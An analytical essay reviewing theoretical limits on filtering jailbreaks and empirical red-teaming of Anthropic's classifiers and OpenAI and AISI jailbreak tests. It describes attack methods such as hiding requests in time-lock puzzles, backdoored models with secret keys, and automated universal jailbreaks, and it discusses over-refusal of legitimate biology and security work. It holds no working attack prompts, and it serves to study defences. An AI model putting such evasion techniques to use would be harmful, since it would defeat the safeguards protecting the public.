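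The theorem again assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that the model's answers are varied enough to conceal one. It also assumes that neither the model nor the filter can measure harm directly. Harm appears only later, in the world, where "solving" an answer may take far longer than the model or the filter could spend on it. The result therefore holds even for a filter with more computing time than the model. The paper's everyday example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from clients with certain characteristics.

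The proof's weak point is that it relies on a specially chosen measure of harm as well as a specially chosen model. Under that measure, an innocent-looking text counts as harmful because it conceals a locked message. The theorem shows that no filter could enforce some definitions of harm, but it doesn't show that the definitions developers use for weapons or cyberattacks are among them. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for making a nerve agent are fairly easy to recognise. To evade such a filter, an attacker would need a model that can conceal its answer in ordinary prose, and would then have to spend time unlocking it.

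The paper also considers filters that rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it. Rewriting might destroy a hidden message while keeping the prompt's meaning. The impossibility result for these filters depends on watermarks (hidden marks in a text) that survive the same kinds of rewriting. Current methods cannot produce watermarks that survive every edit, so this result is more conditional than the other two.

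### How far the theorems reach

For Theorem 1, Ball and colleagues take an existing model and add a routine that searches each prompt for a hidden puzzle, solves it and obeys the message inside. No developer would build a chatbot this way on purpose, so the theorem does not show that every model can be broken, let alone with few resources. Quanta Magazine overstates the results when it concludes that they should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology.

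Ball and colleagues admit that the model may be contrived, but reply that flaws in cryptography that looked artificial on paper have repeatedly led to real attacks. Their example is a weakness in smart contracts, programs that move money on the Ethereum network. People had regarded it as a theoretical edge case until a thief used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. The example is a good reason not to dismiss a flaw because it looks odd, but it is less useful for judging how likely this flaw is. The Ethereum weakness was already present in contracts that people used, whereas Ball and colleagues had to add the flaw to their model.

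The revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), makes a better argument. If an outside body imposes a filter without seeing the model's internals, the filter has to work for any model behind it, so one counterexample rules out a guarantee. An outside tester would also struggle to notice the added routine, because the modified model almost always handles ordinary prompts exactly as the original does. This strongly supports the paper's recommendation that government auditors be allowed to inspect a model's parameters. It matters less to a company such as Anthropic, which trains both the model and the classifiers and can inspect them.

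The theorem also doesn't account for the model's own refusals. Once the model unlocks the hidden request, it has the request in plain form and could refuse it, but the proof assumes that it will answer. A model that reliably refused plain requests would be safe from this attack. Refusal training is not that reliable in practice, but an attacker still has to get past both the filter and the model's refusals.

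The 2026 paper adds experiments to show that the theory matters in practice. It tested two small public filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. The filter with 8 billion parameters let through about a third of them, and the one with 2 billion let through about four-fifths. Disguising the prompts to exploit the gap in computing power between filter and model usually raised these shares. Only the increase is relevant to the theorem, because a filter that lets through an undisguised jailbreak has failed for some reason other than lack of time. Both filters are also much weaker than what a leading developer can afford.

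In October 2025, Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues published an attack inspired by the theorem. It used no real cryptography and obtained forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots, including Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Quanta Magazine attributes its success to filters too weak to decipher the hidden requests, but Ball and colleagues describe the attack as getting past safeguards trained into the models themselves. If Ball and colleagues are right, the attack is better evidence about refusal training than about outside filters.

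The proofs don't establish the 2026 paper's conclusion that resources invested in safety "must match or exceed" those invested in capability. They concern the computing time a filter has for each request, not a company's budget. They show only that weaker filters have no general guarantee, and a filter without one can still stop nearly every attacker.

### Three other arguments for impossibility

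Other researchers have reached similar conclusions less rigorously, from different assumptions. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, statistically analyse a model's own safety training, without a filter. They split a prompt into a concept, such as a particular weapon, and a query, the wording around it. The concept determines which answers are possible, and the query only changes how likely each one is. The attacker keeps the concept, varies the query and succeeds once the total probability of harmful answers passes a small threshold.

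Their main assumption is that safety training makes harmful answers unlikely without removing them. They also assume that the attacker can shift the model's probabilities by up to some distance ε towards harm. The chance that a jailbreak exists is then at least

1 − γ(1 − Φ(a))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The quantity a grows with the attacker's reach ε and with the number of possible harmful answers relative to safe ones. As a grows, Φ(a) approaches 1 and so does the whole expression. Su and colleagues think this is the realistic case, because there are countless ways to write a harmful answer and developers can add only so many safe ones.

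A larger γ, by contrast, lowers the minimum chance of a jailbreak. This factor measures how heavily safety training has concentrated the model's behaviour in the region that the attacker cannot push into harm. If Φ(a) is 0.99 and γ is 10, the chance of a jailbreak is at least 90%. If γ is 100, the minimum falls to zero and the theorem gives no information. Jailbreaks are therefore "unpreventable" only if safety training falls short of a certain strength, and the paper does not measure γ for a real model. It also assumes the attacker's reach without estimating how much effort that reach would take to achieve.

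The theory led to a modest practical improvement. Su and colleagues treated the theorem's assumptions as things they could change. They modified the part of the training formula that keeps a model close to its earlier self, so that it no longer pulls the model back towards harmful answers. In a test on a small open model using HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the average attack success rate across plain requests and ten attack methods fell from 42% to 37%.

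In *Jailbreak Paradox*, Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024) argue that some models will always lack a highly accurate jailbreak classifier. They reason that if the most powerful model that can be jailbroken had such a classifier, combining the two would produce an even more powerful model, which is a contradiction. They compare their approach to undecidability results, which show that no program can answer certain questions correctly in every case.

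The argument has gaps. There may be no most powerful model, just as there is no largest number. Also, if the classifier were perfect, the combined model could not be jailbroken. It would then not be a more powerful example of a jailbreakable model, so there would be no contradiction. The paper describes itself as a work in progress.

Their other theorem is more plausible. If one model is at least as good as another at everything and better at something, the weaker model cannot detect every jailbreak of the stronger one. For example, a filter that cannot read a language cannot judge a request written in it. Rao and colleagues tested this with three models of very different ability in Tamil, each judging nine replies to jailbreak attempts. GPT-4o, the strongest, judged seven correctly, though only one of the three it had written itself. The weakest, Llama 2, got none right. Nine replies are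 far too few to establish a general pattern. The theorem also applies only if the weaker model is no better than the stronger one at anything, including spotting jailbreaks, and developers train classifiers specifically to be better at that.

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) use a series of proof sketches to argue that filtering cannot reduce the rate of harmful answers below a "harm floor" that is greater than zero. Like Su and colleagues, they assume that every answer that was possible before safety training remains possible afterwards. They also assume that the filter can query the model only a limited number of times for each prompt.

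To test this, they gave several models cybersecurity prompts and prompts from a public set of unsafe requests. The filters sampled up to 64 answers for each prompt and chose one that looked low in risk. The table shows the share of chosen answers that counted as harmful with the simplest filter, which was also the most effective in most cases.

| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
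| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron Super (70 billion) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

These rates were still falling at the largest query budget. For the biggest model, going from 16 queries to 64 removed another quarter of the remaining harm. The decline had slowed, but three data points are too few to show whether it would level off above zero. One of the paper's theorems gives a lower limit proportional to d/m, where d measures the complexity of the harmful behaviour and m is the number of queries. That limit shrinks towards zero as m grows, so the theorem supports a minimum harm rate for any fixed number of queries, but not one that holds however many queries are used.

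A more basic problem with the measurement is that Dutt and colleagues labelled answers as harmful by looking for keywords and phrases, such as exploit terminology and step-by-step instructions, and for signs of refusal. A good explanation of how to defend a website against an attack may contain the same terms as instructions for the attack. If the labels wrongly count 5% of harmless answers as harmful, the measured rate will stay near 5% even when the true rate is zero. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that they used no human evaluation and that their floors are not definitive lower bounds.

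The filters in the experiment also had to return one of the model's answers. A deployed classifier can return nothing, which is the obvious response when all 64 samples look bad. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well filters choose the least bad answer than of how well they block bad ones.

### Ways around the proofs

Each proof depends on assumptions that a developer can try to make false. Refusing every prompt would do this but defeat the purpose of the model. Restricting which prompts the model accepts is more useful, though only for narrow products, since a general assistant has to accept almost anything. Theorem 1 requires a large and varied set of harmless prompts in which to hide a puzzle. A customer-service bot that accepted only 1,000 fixed questions would give an attacker about ten bits of information, far too few to hide a puzzle.

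A developer could also make the filter as capable as the model. Theorem 1 would not apply to such a filter, but the developer would have to run a second large model on every request. Ball and colleagues object that someone would have to align the filter too, and that anyone with a trustworthy filter of that ability could use it in place of the model. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a filter only has to answer yes or no. Its developer can train it for that alone, without the conflict between helping and refusing that makes chatbots vulnerable.

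However, even a filter with more computing time than the model would fail if the model had been sabotaged. In two further theorems, Ball and colleagues suppose that the model holds a secret key that lets attackers send it hidden instructions. The filter then fails for the same reason that an eavesdropper cannot read an encrypted message. Protection has to come from control over who trains the model and how.

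An option that needs less compute is a check that reads the model's internal state as it works. Once the model has unlocked a hidden request, it has already done the computation that the filter didn't have time to do, and the result should be in that internal state. Theorem 1 applies only to filters without this access. That doesn't prove such a check would work, because the developer must still train it to recognise the request there. Monitoring after the conversation also avoids the time limit, because it can take as long as the model did, but by then the user has the answer.

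The most thorough way to avoid these limits is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. Su and colleagues, and Dutt and colleagues, assume that harmful answers survive safety training, which isn't true if the model never had the knowledge to produce them. Quanta Magazine calls retraining on carefully selected data "challenging, at best", because modern models learn from nearly the whole internet. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) showed that it is feasible at a small scale by removing text on dangerous biology from the training data and training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

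They then tried to train the knowledge back into the filtered models, which is a harder test than jailbreaking. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. This resistance to retraining matters most for open-weight models, where users can remove every outside filter.

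The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. It is also unclear how well the result carries over to much larger models, which may be able to work out the missing facts from related ordinary science.

Filtering training data suits narrow, specific knowledge. Much of what makes a biological weapon feasible consists of particular facts and procedures that most users never need, and these appear in a small share of documents that a classifier can find. Finding software bugs, however, is hard to separate from understanding software. A model learns to do it from ordinary code, by following what a program does with its input and noticing where the programmer's assumptions fail. If a developer removed published exploits and hacking tutorials, the model would lose some known techniques but could probably rediscover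 many of them. Removing the underlying skill would also remove much of what makes the model good at programming, including its ability to find and fix its own mistakes.

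## Anthropic's classifiers: what a strong defence achieves and costs

If a developer can't remove a dangerous skill without ruining the model, it has to control what people use the skill for. Anthropic does this mainly with classifiers. Since early 2025 it has published test results for several versions, covering how hard each was to break, how many harmless requests it blocked and how much computing it needed.

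Preventing even one kind of harmful help had proved difficult. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried only to stop models from helping to make a bomb. Every defense they tested, including a classifier they built themselves, failed against at least one attack. Their classifier stopped 320 of 321 known jailbreaks, but the remaining one worked every time.

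### From written rules to training data

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's classifiers. The method begins with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow the model to explain high-school chemistry but not to help purify restricted chemicals.

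A model without safety training then writes requests that fall under each rule, together with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rewords these examples, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise a forbidden subject in unfamiliar wording. The researchers also add ordinary harmless requests, because a classifier trained only on weapons chemistry might learn to block chemistry in general. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

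The first version used two classifiers. One checked the user's prompt. The other estimated, after each token of the model's answer, how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. Users could therefore see the answer as the model wrote it, without waiting for a check at the end.

A classifier's effectiveness also depends on the software around it. During testing, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced the success to this error.

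### The first version under attack

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. Over two months, participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports contained answers to all ten questions, but nine contained answers to more than six. Anthropic also rewarded partial success, and paid out $95,000 in total.

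Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a universal jailbreak the goal, because he thought a technique that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need reliable, detailed help with nearly every step of making a weapon. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

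That reasoning holds for a novice with no other source of help. An expert who is stuck on one step needs only that step, so Willison's objection is stronger for skilled attackers. The steps probably aren't independent either, since a technique that works on one question is likely to work on similar ones.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. For the next version, the researchers expanded the list of permitted subjects, adjusted the thresholds and used smaller classifiers. Adding these classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7%. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so the increase is about 19 refusals, which could be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

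In automated tests, the new classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. But Anthropic had generated the attacks in advance, so the test could not measure how well the classifiers would hold up against people who learn from each refusal.

A public challenge in February 2025 was a better test of that. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. The participant count excludes anyone who failed to pass the first question. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. By the end of the week, four participants had, one with a universal jailbreak, and they shared $55,000.

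Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have had a harder time. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses. Both points are fair, but a well-funded group could spend far more than a week and $55,000.

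### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Further testing showed that the separate classifiers could miss a harmful exchange when the prompt and the answer each looked harmless on their own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced these classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer alongside the prompt.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, but scored 32.3% and 49% under two of the attacks. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore get much worse answers. The researchers find this only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks' scores suggests that other attacks could degrade the answers less.

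The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the pair it replaced. To reduce this, the researchers first ran a check that uses less compute on everything and passed only doubtful cases to the stronger classifier. The first check can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because the stronger classifier reviews doubtful cases before any are refused.

In the final design, the first check is a probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal activity into a score for how suspicious the exchange looks. The model has already computed that activity, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one of Google's open models, Cunningham and colleagues calculate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe, against roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The theorem about fast filters doesn't apply to checks that use the model's internal activity. The probe passes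 about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the system then combines both scores with nearly equal weight. The two tend to make different mistakes, so they do better together than either does alone.

The researchers had human testers attack four designs. They called a flaw high-risk if one technique got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak had to get all eight answered in that much detail.

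| Design | Messages from testers | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks among them | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer checks | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two-stage system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

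The reduction in added computing is large and easy to believe. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% for the final design, down from 23.7% a year earlier.

The improvement in security is less certain, because the testers found so few flaws. If the final design were no better than the old one, testers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk flaws in 198,000 messages, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The differences among the three newer designs could easily be chance. Together, though, the newer designs had eight flaws in 993,000 messages, less than half the old rate. That is moderately good evidence that reading the prompt and answer together helped, although the designs guarded different models and the terms of the bounty changed between tests.

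The zeros in the table count only universal jailbreaks found in the bounty program. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. For the final design, the zero covers an estimated 1,736 hours of work by the people who happened to take part.

The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic claims compares the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The drop is only about a third when compared with the old design's rate in the newer study, 0.073%. The final design also refuses slightly more often than the two designs before it.

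### Why false alarms outnumber attacks

Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, most refused requests are harmless, because attacks are much rarer still. Suppose that 100 of 10 million requests are malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It raises 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real, even though the classifier is right 99.9% of the time.

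If the developer widens the safety margin so that the classifier catches 99.9% of malicious requests but flags 1% of harmless ones, it stops about one more attack on average and blocks some 90,000 more harmless requests. Blocking that many would be far too much to prevent a prank, but perhaps justified to prevent an attack that could start an epidemic. A wider margin reduces missed attacks only by blocking more harmless requests, whereas a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error.

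Some honest users set off more false alarms than others. Someone who asks for recipes will almost never trigger a weapons classifier, while a toxicologist or a network engineer may do so every day. The average false-alarm rate can therefore be low even when people in some professions can't use the product.

A developer also can't simply ban everyone who sets off an alarm, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of setting off at least one. The developer has to look for patterns over many requests, which requires keeping a record of them.

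### The wide margin around Fable 5

Anthropic extended its classifiers for the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. They covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation, in which a competitor copies a model's abilities by training on its answers. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
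| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing security updates, studying past attacks | Allow, though the classifier will block some by mistake |

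The prohibited category contains work that helps attackers far more than defenders, but Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some techniques even from this category, such as evading detection software.

The line between high and low risk is harder to apply, because for vulnerabilities it depends on what other models can do. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find a flaw if many widely available models could find it, but not if only a top expert could. A request to check code for bugs may turn up either kind, and the classifier can hardly predict which before the model has checked the code. The line also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. Both problems give Anthropic a reason to block more than it would like.

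Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user, so after a false alarm the user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. According to early figures in Anthropic's launch announcement, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, which means that up to one in twenty did. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many requests and some of the blocks were intentional, but it does suggest that the wide margin affected many people.

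The fallback also limits what an attacker can get without a jailbreak. According to the model's system card, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of hacking skill, because the classifiers kept passing the work to Opus 4.8. With the fallback switched off, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests. Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in those tests, so they show only that the classifiers recognise undisguised hacking.

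### Narrowing the biology classifier

The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic blocked almost all requests when it launched Fable 5. Harmful and useful work can look the same in this field. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the germ the vaccine protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic knew the block would frustrate legitimate users, but says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

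The August 2026 update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, by Anthropic's count. Staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. This was quick because the rules are separate from the classifier, as Sharma and colleagues had intended. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to a weaker model, now Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic accepts that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

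The company did not publish a matching figure for harmful requests. It says only that it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on them. Anthropic describes the classifier as both better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and working with a smaller margin, but doesn't separate the effects of these changes. If the gain came entirely from the first, honest users benefited with no loss of security, but if the smaller margin contributed, a few more harmful requests may now get through.

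In cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic chose a wide margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking than Fable 5. The company says Fable 5.1's improved safeguards still produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Opus 5's.

### More effort, but no guarantee

Before launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bug bounty and found no universal jailbreak. Another outside tester tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on single-message harmful requests about cyberattacks, and none worked. That result is encouraging but limited, since a serious attacker would also try unpublished techniques and multiple messages.

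Fable 5 resisted Anthropic's automated attacker better than the company's earlier public models did. The attacker could take up to 400 turns and start again whenever the safeguards blocked it. Anthropic says it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic tasks, which suggests that some succeeded on simpler tasks. In the announcement, Anthropic also discloses that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

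Attackers who adapt to a defense have beaten published defenses before. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The number of hours people need to break a defense is an incomplete measure of its security, because an attacker who can automate the search may need few of them.

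The classifiers have still made jailbreaking much more work. Before them, a technique from the internet could be enough, whereas the known universal jailbreaks of guarded models took skilled people days of effort or specialised tools. Anthropic aims only to make any remaining universal jailbreaks so slow and difficult that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

That aim depends on monitoring as much as on classifiers, which is why Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention with Fable 5. The requirement covered all traffic on Mythos-class models, including business customers' traffic. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Banks, hospitals and law firms objected that storing their data would break privacy rules, and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models.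 CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company dropped the requirement less than three months after the launch. If a customer now keeps no records with Anthropic, the company is less likely to notice someone spreading an attack over many innocent-looking requests.

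## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of successive models

One way to test safeguards meant to make jailbreaks slow and difficult is to time an expert trying to find one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, has done this with models from several developers. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. OpenAI has since disclosed the same outcome for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. AISI reported only partial success against Claude Fable 5 before its launch.

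### What expert hours measure

AISI's testers pose as attackers and try to get answers that violate a developer's policies. Developers take part voluntarily, often before a launch, and use the findings to fix their safeguards. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic gave government researchers systems at several stages of development, non-public configurations and data about its classifiers.

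AISI calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests to a given model, but this definition doesn't specify how wide the range must be. In its timed comparisons, AISI measured how many hours an expert needed to develop a jailbreak that made the model provide forbidden information almost as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The hours reflect an attacker who adapts, which a success rate on a fixed set of attacks does not. They are also easy to relate to real attackers, since a curious amateur may give up after an evening and a criminal group could pay a specialist for months.

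The time needed to find a jailbreak depends on the tester as well as the model. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. Experts bring techniques from earlier tests, and the time they spent learning them isn't counted. Testers who can see how the safeguards work will also be faster than outsiders. The hours measure only discovery, so once someone publishes a jailbreak, the next person may need only a few minutes to use it.

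A single time is also a poor estimate of the average. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every hour, so that the time to a jailbreak follows an exponential distribution. If the one recorded success took six hours, the 95% confidence interval for the average time runs from 1.6 to 237 hours. Real testers build on partial progress, so their times probably vary less. Still, we can't tell from one team's six hours whether another team would need a few hours or two weeks.

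### A fortyfold difference between two models

For the Trends Report, AISI compared two unnamed leading models, released six months apart in 2024–2025, in tests concerning biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known technique against the older model. The newer one required a new attack that took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. The attack on the older model succeeded 98% of the time, and the attack on the newer one 89%. AISI cautions that these percentages measure only whether the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate or a novice could have used them.

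Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If both models were equally hard to break and the chance of success were constant over time, the probability that the second took at least r times as long as the first would be 1/(1 + r). Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes, which gives a probability of about 2%. The size of the gap is much less certain. If each model's chance of being broken was constant over time, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to about 1,600.

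The gap also shouldn't be read as six months of progress across the industry. AISI found large differences that had nothing to do with release dates:

| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Provider (two recent models, biological misuse) | 30 minutes | About 10 times as long |
| Type of request (same model) | 10 minutes, non-biological | 5 hours, biological |
| Access to the model's parameters | 20 minutes, open-weight | 5 hours, well-defended closed model |

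AISI attributes most of this variation to how much work a company puts into its safeguards and where it uses them. More capable models aren't automatically safer. In data from a public attack competition, scores on the science test GPQA explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack (R² = 0.097).

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI published the next result, which concerned cyberattacks. According to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety document updated on 24 April, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted over several turns. OpenAI then made several changes to its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final fix because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

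OpenAI says that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from the company's other outside tests. This is evidence that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses those testers had found, but it doesn't show how long AISI's experts would have needed to find a new jailbreak.

AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response to AISI's findings. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round up to the card's publication on 9 July, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the jailbroken model appeared to keep its hacking ability on public benchmarks. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks, but AISI expects further testing to reveal similar ones.

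This is stronger evidence than a single break because OpenAI could respond after each round, and AISI still got through in the next. The repairs seem to have blocked particular attacks more than they fixed the underlying weakness. OpenAI also had no reason to exaggerate a failure of its own product. The company says that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those on earlier models. Those safeguards may have reduced ordinary misuse, but AISI's experts still got past them before long.

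AISI's testers had unusual help. They could read the reasoning of the safety monitor, a model that checks GPT-5.6's output, and the exact wording of the policy it enforced. They also saw immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. A criminal would have none of this help and would risk losing an account along the way, so would probably need longer. OpenAI calls the access it gave outside testers for this release "unprecedented", which makes it hard to compare the GPT-5.6 result with the six hours for GPT-5.5. If testers had more help with GPT-5.6, its safeguards could be stronger than GPT-5.5's even if breaking them took no longer.

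The difference in subject also complicates comparisons with the 2025 results. AISI describes biological misuse as one of the most heavily defended areas. Cyber safeguards have to let through a lot of legitimate security work that resembles an attack. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biological cases but only 80.6% of the cyber cases. The figures of seven hours for biology in 2025 and six for cyberattacks in 2026 therefore don't show that defenses failed to improve.

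OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known software vulnerabilities. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary model. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model at first solved 10.0%, and after further repairs it solved none.

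The zero applies to one attack that OpenAI already knew about. The 83.0% is more broadly relevant because it shows that a jailbreak can leave a model's abilities almost intact, unlike the jailbreaks that weakened Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's tests.

### Different accounts of the Fable 5 test

AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, published in spring 2026, covered the model's hacking ability, not its resistance to jailbreaks. AISI did test Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model includes the institute's own account of the tests.

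Within a few hours, AISI's testers developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions in areas such as vulnerability discovery and exploitation. With about two more days of testing, they extended it to tasks in which the model uses tools, and the model sometimes completed several malicious steps. They could not reliably get the model to finish a long task. AISI was still testing when Fable 5 launched on 9 June.

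AISI called these results interim. It had little time and had to adapt its methods substantially to long tasks, so it warned that the hours did not measure Fable 5's robustness relative to other models. The time of over two days for Fable 5 therefore cannot be compared directly with the six hours for GPT-5.5.

Anthropic's summaries were briefer and more favourable. In its launch announcement, Anthropic mentioned AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak, but in a statement three days later, relayed by Quartz (2026), it mentioned only that no tester had found one. Both summaries were consistent with AISI's account, but neither included the finding that experts had got answers to single harmful questions within hours.

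Whether AISI's attack counts as a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. Anthropic defines the term in a footnote to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) as a prompt, script or harness (software that runs the model) that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. AISI's attack clearly did not meet that definition. It might have met the looser description in the Trends Report, under which an attack only has to work across a range of malicious requests, though AISI did not call the attack universal.

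The part AISI lacked matters because OpenAI assumes in its threat model that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so an attacker needs a technique that keeps working. If each step has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards and a single block ends the attempt, the chance of completing 50 steps is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. An attacker who can retry blocked steps will do much better, but needs more time and triggers more alerts.

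Other testers also struggled with these safeguards. Trajectory Labs, a private testing firm, used a jailbreak to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser, but needed five days to adapt the method from an earlier version of the safeguards to the launch version. The firm spent about five more days using the automated technique AISI had announced in February. It got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs, another firm, spent about 20 hours trying to get the model to help with ransomware and failed.

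These firms mostly tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, as did most participants in the bug bounty. In the public part of the bounty, roughly 1,000 hours of effort against Opus 4.8 produced two narrow jailbreaks on simpler tasks. The private part targeted Fable 5 itself, and none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded. Anthropic acknowledges that participants couldn't automate their attacks through its programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a determined attacker would want to do. The company expected the classifiers to withstand only "several days of continuous attack" by top experts.

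### The models that followed

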